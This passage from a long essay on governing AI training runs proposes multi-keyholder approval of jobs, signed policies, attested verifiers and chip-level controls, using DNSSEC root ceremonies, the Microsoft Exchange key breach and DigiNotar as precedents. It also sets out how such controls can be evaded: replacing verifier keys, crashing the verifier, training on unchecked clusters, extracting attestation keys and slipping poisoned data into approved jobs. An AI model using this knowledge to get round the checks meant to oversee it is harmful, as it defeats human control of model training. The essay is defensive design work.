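| Start the same job by hand, outside the scheduler | No effect | Blocks use of the result | Stops it |
| Fine-tune inside an approved interactive session | No effect | Blocks use of the result | Stops it only if the session had no permission to open those weights |
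| Swap the deployed model for another | No effect | Stops it | No effect if the substitute is unencrypted |
| Copy stored weights to an outside machine | No effect | No effect | Leaves the copy unreadable |
| Copy weights from a server's memory after decryption | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Put poisoned data in an approved job | No effect | No effect | No effect |

In the table rows where the loading gate blocks use of the result, the unapproved model still exists. The lab's own systems won't run it, but anyone who gets a decrypted copy out of the building can. The table also assumes, as Tan and colleagues do, that nobody has tampered with the gates. A chief executive who can replace the scheduler's software can bypass its gate.

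Approval should depend on which weights a job opens. Any job that reads the lab's best model, or anything descended from it, should need approval even if it runs for ten minutes on one chip. A lab might be tempted to exempt small runs to keep the number of requests down, but small runs are the hardest to catch, and the weekend job would then need no approval. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did, so a small job on a big model may be the one most worth checking.

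### Two thousand jobs a day

That rule covers a great many jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that the lab launches 2,000 a day and that three keyholders each spend five minutes on every manifest. The reviews would take 500 person-hours a day. If five keyholders shared the work equally, each would have to sign 1,200 manifests and work 100 hours every day. At ten seconds per manifest, each would need only about three hours and 20 minutes, but nobody can judge a dataset in ten seconds, so they would be approving jobs without reviewing them.

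The real numbers may be higher because AI agents now start much of the work. Soni reported for Reuters in September 2026 (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*) that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Most of their work isn't training, so this isn't a count of training jobs. But if each agent launched one training job a day, the keyholders would need 7,500 person-hours a day.

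Anthropic handles the volume with software. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an automated monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions, or nearly 700 a day. If three people each spent five minutes on only the blocked decisions, the reviews would take about 170 person-hours a day. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The reported figures are Anthropic's own.

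Human review is already under strain in ordinary programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Google long ago passed the point where people could approve every launch. Its Borg system starts more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, or over 6,000 a second, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025).

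### Signing the rules

The quorum therefore has to sign the rules, and automated signers have to apply them to individual jobs. A short policy might contain three:

- A job that opens none of the lab's protected checkpoints needs only an automated signature.
- A job that opens a protected checkpoint needs signatures from the data-review service and the launch service, and must run with logging and monitoring.
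- Any exception to these rules, any release of a model to customers or to the lab's own agents, and any change to the policy needs three of the five keyholders.

The engineer's database job falls under the second rule and starts within minutes, without a director's approval. The chief executive's weekend job has no data review and no logs, so the automated services can't approve it and it goes to the keyholders. If one job in a hundred needs their approval, they see 20 a day, which takes each of the five keyholders an hour. That is still a lot for an outside director, so the lab would want exceptions to be much rarer.

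The signers must work out which rule applies from facts they can check, such as the hash of the checkpoint a job opens. If they rely on a label the engineer types in, engineers in a hurry are likely to label risky jobs "low risk".

The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, already divides authority in this way. Its most important keys, the root keys, stay offline, and changes need signatures from a threshold number of them. The root keys sign a list of which other keys may sign, not the software itself. Holders of some of those other keys can delegate limited authority, such as over only some of the files. Whoever delegated the authority can revoke it by signing a new list that omits the key.

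Sigstore built its root of trust on this framework. *A New Kind of Trust Root* (2021) names five initial keyholders, who worked at Red Hat, Google, New York University and Purdue University. Each has a hardware key, and a majority, three by default, must agree before anyone can change the policy or authorise a new subordinate key. Sigstore keeps a separate set of online keys. A lab could copy this arrangement almost unchanged, but Sigstore's keyholders don't all answer to the same chief executive, as a lab's own staff would.

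The Update Framework also describes attacks that a signed policy must withstand. Suppose the keyholders tighten the rules in March. February's policy still carries three valid signatures, so an administrator could put it back and the verifier would accept it. To prevent this, the policy needs a version number, and the verifier has to refuse any version older than the last one it accepted. An administrator could instead block the March policy, so each version also needs an expiry date. The verifier also has to count distinct keys rather than signatures, or the chief executive could meet a threshold of three by signing three times with one key.

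However, the lab's design would break one of the framework's rules, which is that online keys, the ones machines use automatically, must not serve any role that users ultimately trust for the files they install. The lab's scheduler would trust such keys for every routine job, so anyone who stole them could approve jobs at will. The lab can limit the damage by requiring two automated signatures from separately run services, as Google does when it wants separate approvals from the build system, the vulnerability scanner and the testers. It can also make the keys valid for only a day and only for particular kinds of job. For the models it deploys, where the stakes are highest, the lab can keep the framework's rule by accepting only the keyholders' offline signatures. A lab might deploy a few dozen models a year, few enough for people to examine properly.

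Google's system is the best precedent for gating jobs, but it makes an exception for much of the work that an AI lab would need to gate. Changing a policy in that system requires a reviewed code change, much like the third rule above. However, services without access to sensitive data can run under looser policies or none. Google also writes that some work, such as the "iterative development of machine learning code", does not suit human code review before deployment. It uses other controls for that work but doesn't describe them.

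### A valid signature on a bad model

In 2020 it emerged that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. In the usual account, they altered the software before the company signed it, so they didn't need the signing key. This fits with Lees and Chuvakin, who cite the case among attacks on build systems and updates, though Coalition for Secure AI mentions it in passing as a leak of signing keys. Customers' machines accepted the updates because they carried SolarWinds' genuine signature, which proved who had signed the code but not that it was safe.

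Splitting SolarWinds's key among five people would not have helped, because all five would have seen a normal release from their own build system. A lab could fail in the same way if an insider changed the shared training software to mix 250 extra documents into every dataset after the scheduler had checked the hashes. The manifest would be correct, the training service would sign the checkpoint, and the loader would trace it back to an approved parent without finding anything wrong.

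Google (2023) acknowledged this gap when it described its early work on signing models. Signing doesn't cover a compromised training process or source repository, so Google proposed adding signed provenance, in which the build platform records all the inputs it used. That would catch the 250 documents if the platform detected them, but a compromised platform may write a false record. The manifest therefore also has to list the training software's hash, and the machine's security chip has to confirm that this version is running. Changes to that software should need the same approval as changes to the policy, because anyone who can edit the code that applies the rules can bypass them without changing the policy.

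Some poisoned models will get through anyway. Tan and colleagues accept that checks on files can't rule out backdoors. Their proposed gate can allow a file, block it, or quarantine it if its evidence is incomplete. When the gate quarantines a file, it records which claims are missing and what would fix the file, and a person decides what to do with it. Their paper sets out a plan for testing the gate but has no results yet, so nobody knows how often it would quarantine harmless work.

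### Three to weaken, one to stop

Weakening a control should take three keyholders, while stopping a run should take only one. If the lab wrongly stops a run, it loses some computing time and resumes from the last checkpoint, but if it wrongly switches off a control, it may produce a model that someone copies before anyone notices.

Google's deployment checks work roughly like this. A container needs every approval on its policy's list before it can be deployed. In an emergency, though, a developer can override the check by setting a flag and giving a reason. The system logs the code and alerts the central security team, but nobody has to agree first. That is sensible when a search engine is down, but at an AI lab it would let one person start an unreviewed job, so the lab's emergency route needs a different design.

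"Stop" should be defined narrowly as halting a training run and saving its state. If it covered any process on the cluster, the chief executive could use her key alone to stop the logging service or an audit. Replacing one monitoring program with another is hard to classify, since the new one may be better or may miss things the old one caught. The simplest rule is to treat every policy change as weakening the controls unless it is on a short list of permitted emergency stops.

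One person's power to stop work is also open to abuse. A keyholder with a grudge, or an outside auditor in a fee dispute, could halt the company's main run every morning. But if anyone could restart a run, the chief executive would immediately reverse the halt. A time limit is a reasonable compromise. One keyholder's order might halt a run for 72 hours, during which restarting it would take three keyholders and extending the halt would take a second keyholder's signature. A keyholder acting alone could then stop the run for at most three days, and would have that time to persuade a colleague to extend the halt.

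## What stops an executive from removing the check itself?

The signed policy, its expiry date and the one-person stop work only if the verifier applies them. The verifier would usually run on the lab's own servers, managed by administrators who work for the chief executive. In the weekend case, she wouldn't need signatures from three keyholders if one engineer agreed to alter the verifier.

### Ways round a verifier

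Changing the public keys is the least visible way to defeat the check. If an administrator puts keys that the chief executive controls on the verifier's list, the scheduler still requires three signatures, receives three and logs a valid approval. The real keyholders would find out only if they compared the list with their own copy or wondered why they had stopped receiving requests.

A cruder method is to switch the verifier off. Software crashes, so the lab has to decide in advance whether the scheduler holds every job or lets them all through when the verifier doesn't respond. A lab that loses money while its chips sit idle will be tempted to let jobs through, but then anyone who can crash the verifier can bypass the check.

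An executive could also leave the verifier in place and run the training somewhere it doesn't cover, such as a rented cluster, a new data centre that the security team hasn't reached yet or a few old research machines. Any of these will run the job just as well if somebody brings the data, the code and a readable copy of the starting checkpoint.

A lab has legitimate reasons to change its keys, verifiers and machines. Directors who hold keys leave, verifiers break, and a growing company adds machines every month. A flat ban on such changes wouldn't last long, so the lab has to decide who approves them and who outside the company can see them.

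### The wrong key at Microsoft

A verifier can also fail when nobody has tampered with it. In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, links the hackers to the Chinese government.

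The hackers used a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems sign a token, a digital pass that the mail server accepts in place of a password. With the key, the hackers could make their own passes. These should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but the software that checked passes for businesses and governments accepted them too. According to the Board, the key and this flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed it.

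When the Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. It also didn't know when they had discovered that consumer keys worked on business accounts, according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). Microsoft's investigators had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key during its creation and an adversary with a quantum computer. Requiring a quorum for each use of the key would have been impractical, because a key like this signs logins automatically, all day. It would also be impractical for a lab's automated signers, which approve routine jobs.

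Limiting what each automated key may approve, and for how long, helps only if the verifier checks those limits. Otherwise, a thief with the key for routine launches might use it to approve a policy change, just as attackers used a consumer key to open government mailboxes. Someone outside the infrastructure team should also keep testing the verifier with manifests it should reject, such as one signed with an expired key, one signed with a key for the wrong purpose, and one with two signatures where the rule requires three.

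The US State Department discovered the 2023 breach of Microsoft Exchange Online through an alert its staff had written, using a log that only customers with a premium licence could see. Microsoft published a likely cause that September, admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the post was inaccurate, and corrected it only in March 2024, after the Board's repeated questions. A lab whose verifier had failed might be just as slow to correct its account, so the outside keyholders should receive the verifier's log directly.

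Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into HSMs, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). Its *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that by November 2025 the company had also moved about 95% of the signing machines for Entra ID, its business login service, to confidential computing, which keeps a machine's memory encrypted while it works. Microsoft also says that one hardened library validates 90% of Entra ID's tokens for its own apps. A single library is easier to test and repair than dozens, but one bad change to it can weaken nearly every check at once, so a lab that copied the idea would have to guard that library more closely than anything else.

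### Putting the verifier out of reach

The easiest safeguard is to apply the quorum to the verifier itself. Before a server runs the verifier, its startup software checks that three keyholders signed that exact version, including its list of public keys. This stops an administrator with ordinary rights from editing the list. But something must also check the startup software, and something else must check that. This chain of checks ends at a public key stored in the machine, called the root of trust. Whoever sets up the machine chooses this key and can usually reset it with physical access.

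To remove the check, the chief executive would now need a technician who can rebuild the few servers that run the scheduler, which is harder than getting someone to edit a file but far from impossible. The arrangement mainly makes removal detectable, because an auditor who requests an attestation from those servers every week would see that their software had changed.

A lab that rents its machines could have the cloud company run the verifier. The cloud company would hold the keyholders' public keys and start a job on the lab's reserved chips only if it had three valid signatures. Cloud companies already suspend accounts and limit which chips a customer can use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rates this kind of access control as deployable now.

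The chief executive can't give orders to the cloud company's administrators, but she can ask its head of sales to have the gate removed. Her company may be one of the provider's largest customers, and a provider will normally follow a customer's instructions about its own account. The contract would have to require three keyholders to approve removing the gate, too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warns that profit gives cloud companies a reason to grant too much access. It favors having regulators set the conditions and cloud companies enforce them.

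The provider's own managers can still change this gate, and it doesn't cover machines that the lab owns or rents elsewhere. It also offers little protection where the lab and the cloud company have the same parent, because one executive may control both. A provider could look for unapproved work in the chip-hours, power and network traffic it already measures. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. A provider could easily overlook a small fine-tuning job among a customer's other work.

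The key-release gate makes it harder to move training to servers without the check, because a server can decrypt a checkpoint only after its security chip attests that its software is on the approved list. The chip signs the attestation with a key that its manufacturer built in. A chief executive can still remove the check, but altering the verifier changes its hash, and the server can then no longer decrypt the weights she wants to train.

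Control then passes to whoever runs the key service. If that is the lab's security team, an executive can have them add her software to the list or copy the decryption key. To prevent this, an outside custodian would have to run the service, or the keyholders would have to hold its master key in shares. The chip's maker could also defeat the gate, because the service accepts any attestation that carries the maker's signature. The gate also protects only existing models, because a new pre-training run starts from random weights and has no checkpoint to decrypt.

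The check could also go into the AI chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that sees all data and instructions going in and out and can block work that breaks its rules. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), notes that separate parties may need to make the processor and the enclosure, which would make it harder for one manufacturer to compromise both.

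Writing the rules is among the hardest parts of the design, because a chip can't easily determine from technical information whether an arbitrary computation is dangerous. A lab would need a simpler rule, under which the processor checks only that the manifest has enough signatures and that the code, data and checkpoint match it. The keyholders would judge whether the computation is dangerous.

Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If the owner sets them, the chief executive has the same power over the chips that she had over the servers. To prevent that, the manufacturer would have to install the keyholders' public keys before delivery. Even then, the manufacturer and anyone holding the update keys could change the rules later. Ansari lists the design among ideas that are technically plausible but have no working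 prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a related on-chip control, and that it would take four more years for enough of the chips to be in use. Until then, the chief executive could run the job on older chips.

For now, a lab could require the quorum's approval for any change to the verifier and have an outside custodian run the key service. If the chief executive changed the verifier without that approval, she would lose access to the model, unless she already had a decrypted copy or could fake an attestation.

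### Can the machines prove what they run?

Faking an attestation should be difficult. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that Ansari examines most closely, has keys fused into its silicon at the factory. It runs only firmware with a valid signature and produces a signed report of its state. A protected area of the server's main processor checks that report.

But a large training job runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and every chip and connection would need the same protection. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs that used several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Relying on that account a year later, Ansari judged the technology better suited to checks on a single GPU than to a full frontier training run. Nvidia has since announced a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, and says that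 confidential computing covers all 72 of its GPUs. That would be enough for many fine-tuning jobs, perhaps including the weekend one, but a frontier pre-training run would still span many racks.

Physical access is the bigger weakness. Cloud companies adopted confidential computing mainly to reassure customers who share machines with strangers, and the designs offer less protection against someone who can open the server. Attackers have learned secrets from protected processors by measuring their power use or how long their operations take. Ansari lists a series of successful attacks on SGX, an older Intel design, and sees a substantial though narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail.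 They attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines.

Someone with an extracted key can sign a false report that the approved software is running, and the key service will send the weights. An outside thief would first have to get into the data centre, but the lab's technicians work there every day, so the chief executive has a better chance of arranging such an attack than most hackers do.

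Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should be tamper-evident, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because nobody can make it tamper-proof. That standard would suit a lab, which could have an outside firm seal the servers allowed to receive decryption keys, film them, and inspect them without warning. The inspections would deter a chief executive who expected the board to act on a broken seal.

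### Proposals for chips that need several signatures

Sastry and colleagues describe a shared "start switch" for AI training. Manufacturers would modify chips to begin a job only when all the required parties had signed it. These could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons, which open only when several authorised people act together. They call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it.

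Sastry and colleagues also raise two objections. The first is that everyone with a veto gains great power over technical progress, and well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked useful projects. The second is that the signatories need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the details may be trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that can prove a claim about a run without revealing anything else, might solve the second problem, but Sastry and colleagues say this needs more research.

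Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, focuses on states. He proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Only countries whose AI regulation met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips, and regulators might eventually approve individual frontier training runs in advance. According to Ansari's summary, Belfield would also require every party to approve large runs cryptographically before they start.

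*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the last part of Petrie and colleagues' study, sets out how states could share control of the guarantee processor. During assembly, the manufacturer would put the public keys of major states or groups of states into each device, and every change to the rules would need signatures from all of them. Each update would expire after a period such as three months. If the states couldn't agree on a new update, a majority could extend the current one, so that no single state could make it lapse by refusing to sign.

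The same paper describes how requiring unanimity could backfire. A state might secretly find a flaw that unlocks large numbers of chips, then refuse to sign the update that fixes it and become the only state free of the rules. Partly for this reason, according to the paper, an agreement between states would probably be more stable if the chips only verified what each side was doing. A state that caught its rival cheating could then drop its own limits at once.

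Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a blunter tool in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to all devices at once, so the bodies could not keep one machine running without the rest. Buterin wants it to be possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI becomes dangerous. He calls this a stopgap, since a job that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

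### One leader instead of a state

All of these schemes are meant to restrain companies or countries. A chief executive has fewer resources than a state but is much closer to the machines, and these differences affect most of the design.

Nearly all of these proposals would let the weekend job run. Belfield, like Sastry and colleagues, is concerned with large training runs. Petrie and colleagues would consider always allowing computation on sufficiently small clusters, to protect against governments that abuse the system. Buterin's weekly signature can't block one job without stopping every other job in the world. He chose that feature so that no government could exempt its own military, but a lab needs keyholders who can refuse one manifest while 2,000 others go ahead.

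Unanimity also makes less sense inside a lab. If all five keyholders had to sign every change, a chief executive with one key could block a repair to a verifier she knew to be faulty, just as the cheating state could. If only three had to sign, the other four could make the repair without her.

Chips that only report violations would also be less useful to a board than to a state. A state that learns of a violation can respond in kind, but by the time a board learns on Monday of an unapproved weekend training run, the model may already exist. The board can dismiss the chief executive and delete the checkpoint, but she may have already copied it elsewhere.

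Secrecy is easier for a lab than for rival states, because its directors and auditors already have a duty to keep its secrets. Keeping the keyholders independent is harder, because the head of safety takes orders from the chief executive, whereas the American and Chinese governments don't take orders from each other. A government might also compel several of the lab's keyholders at once.

Ansari gives multi-party control of training runs his lowest rating, "speculative", which he uses for concepts without a clear route to implementation. He writes that no prototype exists. The open questions he lists are how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory doesn't respond, how to choose the signatories, and how long the approvals would delay the start of a run.

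His rating is for schemes that split the start switch among separate parties, mostly governments. A lab that ran its own verifier could answer some of the questions sooner. It could keep the keys in ordinary HSMs, use automated signers for speed, and require only three of five signatures so that signing can go ahead when one or two keyholders don't answer. Choosing the signatories is harder for a lab than for a treaty, because a chief executive usually has a say in who joins the board, who runs safety and which firm does the audit.

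## What do the internet's key ceremonies show?

Since 2010 the internet's domain name system has depended on a signing key that several people must unlock together. The companies that vouch for websites guard their keys in similar ways, and one of them failed badly in 2011. These organisations have already dealt with absent keyholders, broken equipment, key changes and intruders, which a lab would also face.

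### What the root key signs

When someone types example.org into a browser, software called a resolver finds the site's numerical address by asking a chain of servers, starting with those for the root zone, a public file that lists who runs each top-level domain, such as .org or .uk. A forged answer at any step could send the user to a fake site. DNSSEC adds signatures that the resolver can check. A signature from the root confirms .org's key, and a signature from .org confirms example.org's. No higher zone can confirm the root's key, so resolvers hold its public key in advance. That key is their root of trust, and every resolver that checks signatures is a verifier in the same sense as the lab's.

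ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, looks after the secret half of the root key through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which performs what engineers call the IANA functions. Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone itself with working keys, which change every three months according to CircleID (2023), an internet-industry site. The root key signs only the public halves of those working keys, so PTI needs it about four times a year.

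A lab whose keyholders signed a policy and let automated signers sign individual jobs would have the same structure and the same limit. Verisign could sign a false root zone without involving any of the people who guard the root key. But the file is public, and a wrong entry would soon draw complaints.

### A ceremony, step by step

PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out who has to take part. PTI keeps the key in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. A ceremony at either one goes roughly like this:

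1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room.
2. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, open the safes that hold the HSMs and the smart cards.
3. Three of seven "crypto officers" unlock deposit boxes inside the safe with their own metal keys and take out the cards.
4. The three cards activate an HSM.
5. PTI loads Verisign's new public keys, confirms that they are genuine, and has the HSM sign them.
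6. The cards and the HSM go back into the safes, and Verisign receives the signed set.

That makes at least seven people in four roles. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the crypto officers to come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. They are volunteers from the internet's technical community, and ICANN deliberately chooses people who live far apart.

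A ceremony takes two or three hours, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). Participants pass fingerprint and retinal scanners on the way in, and nobody may enter or leave until they have finished. PTI publishes the script, streams the ceremony live and posts the audit footage afterwards. The crypto officers then report to the wider community on whether the ceremony went properly. Their job is to watch the procedure, and nobody asks them whether Verisign's new keys are a good idea.

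The officers take home only the metal keys, while the cards stay in a safe in ICANN's own building. The root key therefore has the usual weakness of a single HSM with a quorum of cards.

PTI keeps encrypted backups of the root key, and seven other people, the recovery key share holders, each have a share of the key that decrypts them. If the HSMs failed, five of the seven would have to meet to rebuild the decryption key, and they would need an administrator, a witness and a safe controller to fetch the backups. PTI requires more people for this than for an ordinary signature, which makes sense because a group that can restore the root key to a new device could also restore it to a device it controls.

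PTI justifies the numbers by calculating that, if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding enough of them to misuse the key is less than one in a million. The binomial formula it uses treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's. On that assumption, the chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about one in 270, so the one-in-a-million figure also depends on the other barriers.

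The same formula gives odds of about one in 860 for the lab's three-of-five rule. If the chief executive is one of the five and has already decided to misuse the key, she needs only two of the other four, and the odds rise to about one in 70. If the head of safety would also sign on her orders, she needs only one of the remaining three, and the odds are about one in seven. A lab that copied ICANN's quorum would get ICANN's odds only if its keyholders were as independent as the formula assumes.

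### A safe that wouldn't open

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo found during routine maintenance that a safe's lock had failed. Kim Davies, the head of PTI, announced a postponement and wrote in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that the ceremony might move to the replica facility in Virginia.

PTI chose to stay and repair the safe. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock while staff took shifts to keep the site secure. In slides for a workshop that June, IANA (2020) reported a four-day delay and listed as one concern whether the work could finish before the crypto officers had to fly home. It was the first postponement in ten years.

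Internet users noticed nothing because PTI signs a quarter ahead. A February ceremony normally covers April to June, so PTI had about six weeks to spare. A lab that wanted signatures from busy outside directors would need similar slack. That is easy to arrange for a policy that changes four times a year, but impossible for a job that has to start within days.

The episode also shows how little the safe protects the key from the organisation that owns it. Anyone who controls the building and can hire a locksmith could open the safe in about 20 hours. If ICANN's managers tried this in secret, the staff, auditors and crypto officers would be the safeguard, but they might not find out. A lab's chief executive would also control the building, and could have the safe opened over a weekend, when fewer people would be there to notice.

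### Ceremonies by post

Two months later, the crypto officers couldn't fly in because of the pandemic. Without a ceremony, the signatures would have expired. Resolvers that check them would then have started rejecting the root zone in July, according to Domain Incite (2020), a trade blog. ICANN's board approved contingency plans on 16 April, a week before the ceremony.

PTI moved the ceremony from Virginia to El Segundo, near its staff, and cut the agenda to the signing itself. Selected crypto officers wrapped their metal keys in opaque material and sent them by secure mail in tamper-evident bags, which were to stay sealed until the cameras were running. Staff in protective clothing stood in for the officers, who took part through a private chat. The officers and the auditor watched on YouTube. The Register had reported beforehand that PTI also considered drilling open the deposit boxes.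 IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that keys were signed for three quarters instead of one, enough to last until the end of March 2021. Fully normal, in-person ceremonies did not resume until 2022.

For a few hours, ICANN's staff held everything they needed to use the root key. They had it with the officers' consent and in public view, and an officer who distrusted the plan could have kept the metal key at home. But ICANN had designed its facilities so that staff could hold a ceremony alone after a disaster, so the outsiders' participation rests on strong custom and a written rule rather than physical necessity.

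A chief executive who wanted to weaken a lab's quorum could make a very similar request, asking the outside keyholders to leave their devices at head office during a travel ban, or just to save them the trip. The lab should therefore write rules in advance for when keyholders can't attend. PTI has such rules, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate chapters for missing officers, unusable sites, stolen keys and lost keys.

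Signing further ahead also has a drawback. PTI planned to hold back the extra signatures until each quarter came, so for up to nine months the root's security depended partly on who could reach a store of finished signatures. This is tolerable for Verisign's keys because the signatures cover known keys for known dates. But if a lab signed nine months of exceptions to its logging rules in advance, anyone who could reach them could bypass those rules without further approval.

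### Changing the root key

The most difficult operation has been replacing the root key. ICANN can generate a new key in an afternoon, but the resolvers that hold the old public key belong to internet providers, companies and universities worldwide, and each resolver has to adopt the new one. Many do so automatically after the new key, signed by the old one, has been in the root zone for long enough. Others need an administrator or a software update to install it.

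ICANN planned the first change of the root key for 11 October 2017 but called it off two weeks beforehand. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), this was because a recently introduced feature let resolvers report which root keys they trusted, and some reported only the old one. The data were noisy, with some resolvers reporting keys that had never existed for the root, but ICANN and Verisign took a year to investigate. They found software that lacked the new key and contacted its developers. The change went ahead in October 2018 with a few disruptions. Wessels and Arends, who work for Verisign and ICANN, blame these on poor preparation by the affected organisations.

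The second change took even longer. PTI generated a new key in 2023, then had to abandon it because the HSMs that held it were about to lose their manufacturer's support. It bought devices from a different vendor and generated another key in April 2024. That key appeared in the root zone in January 2025 and started signing on schedule on 11 October 2026, two and a half years after PTI generated it. Japan's domain registry, JPRS, wrote in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN had declared the change complete on 15 October but was still assessing reports that it had affected some systems. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

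ICANN's leaders couldn't quietly swap the internet's root key even if every crypto officer agreed, because thousands of outsiders hold copies of the old public key and their systems would stop working. The slow, difficult process of changing the root key is a large part of what protects it from its owner. A lab runs its own verifier, so it could replace the public keys in minutes. It could get a little of the same protection by giving copies of its public keys to outsiders who check its signatures for their own purposes, such as a cloud provider or a government customer.

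### DigiNotar's open HSM

Websites rely on a different set of signers, companies called certificate authorities. They sign the certificates that browsers use to check that a public key belongs to a particular site, such as google.com. Browsers come with a list of authorities they trust, and in general any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any site.

The CA/Browser Forum, where these authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, requires at least two trusted people to act together whenever an authority backs up, stores or recovers its private key. Authorities must also generate their root keys from a script, with an auditor watching or reviewing a video. The two-person rule protects the key but doesn't require two people to approve every certificate, because authorities issue too many for that.

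DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, shows why the distinction matters. It collapsed before the Forum adopted the first version of its Baseline Requirements in late 2011, but it already had many of the expected precautions. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation for the Dutch government, describes them. The signing servers stood in a room behind electronic doors, a hand scanner and a PIN lock. The private keys were in HSMs, and an authorised employee had to insert a smart card and enter a PIN to activate one. Two people had to approve each ordinary certificate request.

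After that approval, another employee passed the request on, and the software signed it automatically as long as the right key was active in the HSM.

On 17 June 2011 an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software with known flaws. By 1 July the intruder had tunnelled through the office network to the signing servers, with full administrator rights. Some keys were always active because the servers used them to sign regular lists of cancelled certificates, so the intruder could use the server to request signatures from the HSM without stealing a key or a card. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT eventually counted 531, for names including Google, Skype and the CIA, and couldn't rule out more.

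The two-person approval happened in an office application before the signing step. The HSM could not check whether anyone had approved a request, so it signed whatever the server sent. A lab could unknowingly build the same flaw if five keyholders approved manifests in a well-designed web form and a server then signed them with one always-active key. The verifier has to check the keyholders' own signatures instead of relying on a server's record that they exist.

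DigiNotar also couldn't work out afterwards what had happened. It had no record of when cards were in the HSMs. The HSMs lost their logs whenever someone switched them off, and the servers stored theirs on disks the intruder controlled. Fox-IT could clear only one of the eight servers' authorities, the one for retail card payments, because its smart card had reportedly spent the whole period in a vault. This was the only quorum-like control that worked, and it worked because the vault made the card inconvenient to use.

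This was an outside attack, which Fox-IT traced to Iran. But the intruder needed two weeks, until 1 July, to gain the administrator rights that a chief executive could get by asking one of her staff.

### Browsers as enforcers

DigiNotar found some of the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a daily test that compared issued certificates with office records. The company cancelled those it knew about and hired a security firm, but did not tell the browser makers or the public. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning he had seen in Google's Chrome browser. It appeared because DigiNotar's false certificate had failed an extra check that Chrome made on certificates for Google's own sites. By then someone had used the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

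The browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists, so its certificates produced warnings or errors for their users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, explained in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) that DigiNotar had not told it about the false certificates for six weeks, that nobody knew how many existed, and that attackers were already using them. Mozilla contrasted this with Comodo, another authority that had issued false certificates that year. Comodo had reported the problem immediately, and Mozilla blocked the bad certificates but kept the company on its list. Removal therefore punished concealment more than failure, which gave other authorities a reason to report problems.

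Other companies could stop trusting DigiNotar's certificates without its consent. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, three weeks after the first news reports. The sanction worked because those other companies controlled the software that checked the certificates, and they lost little by dropping one small authority among many.

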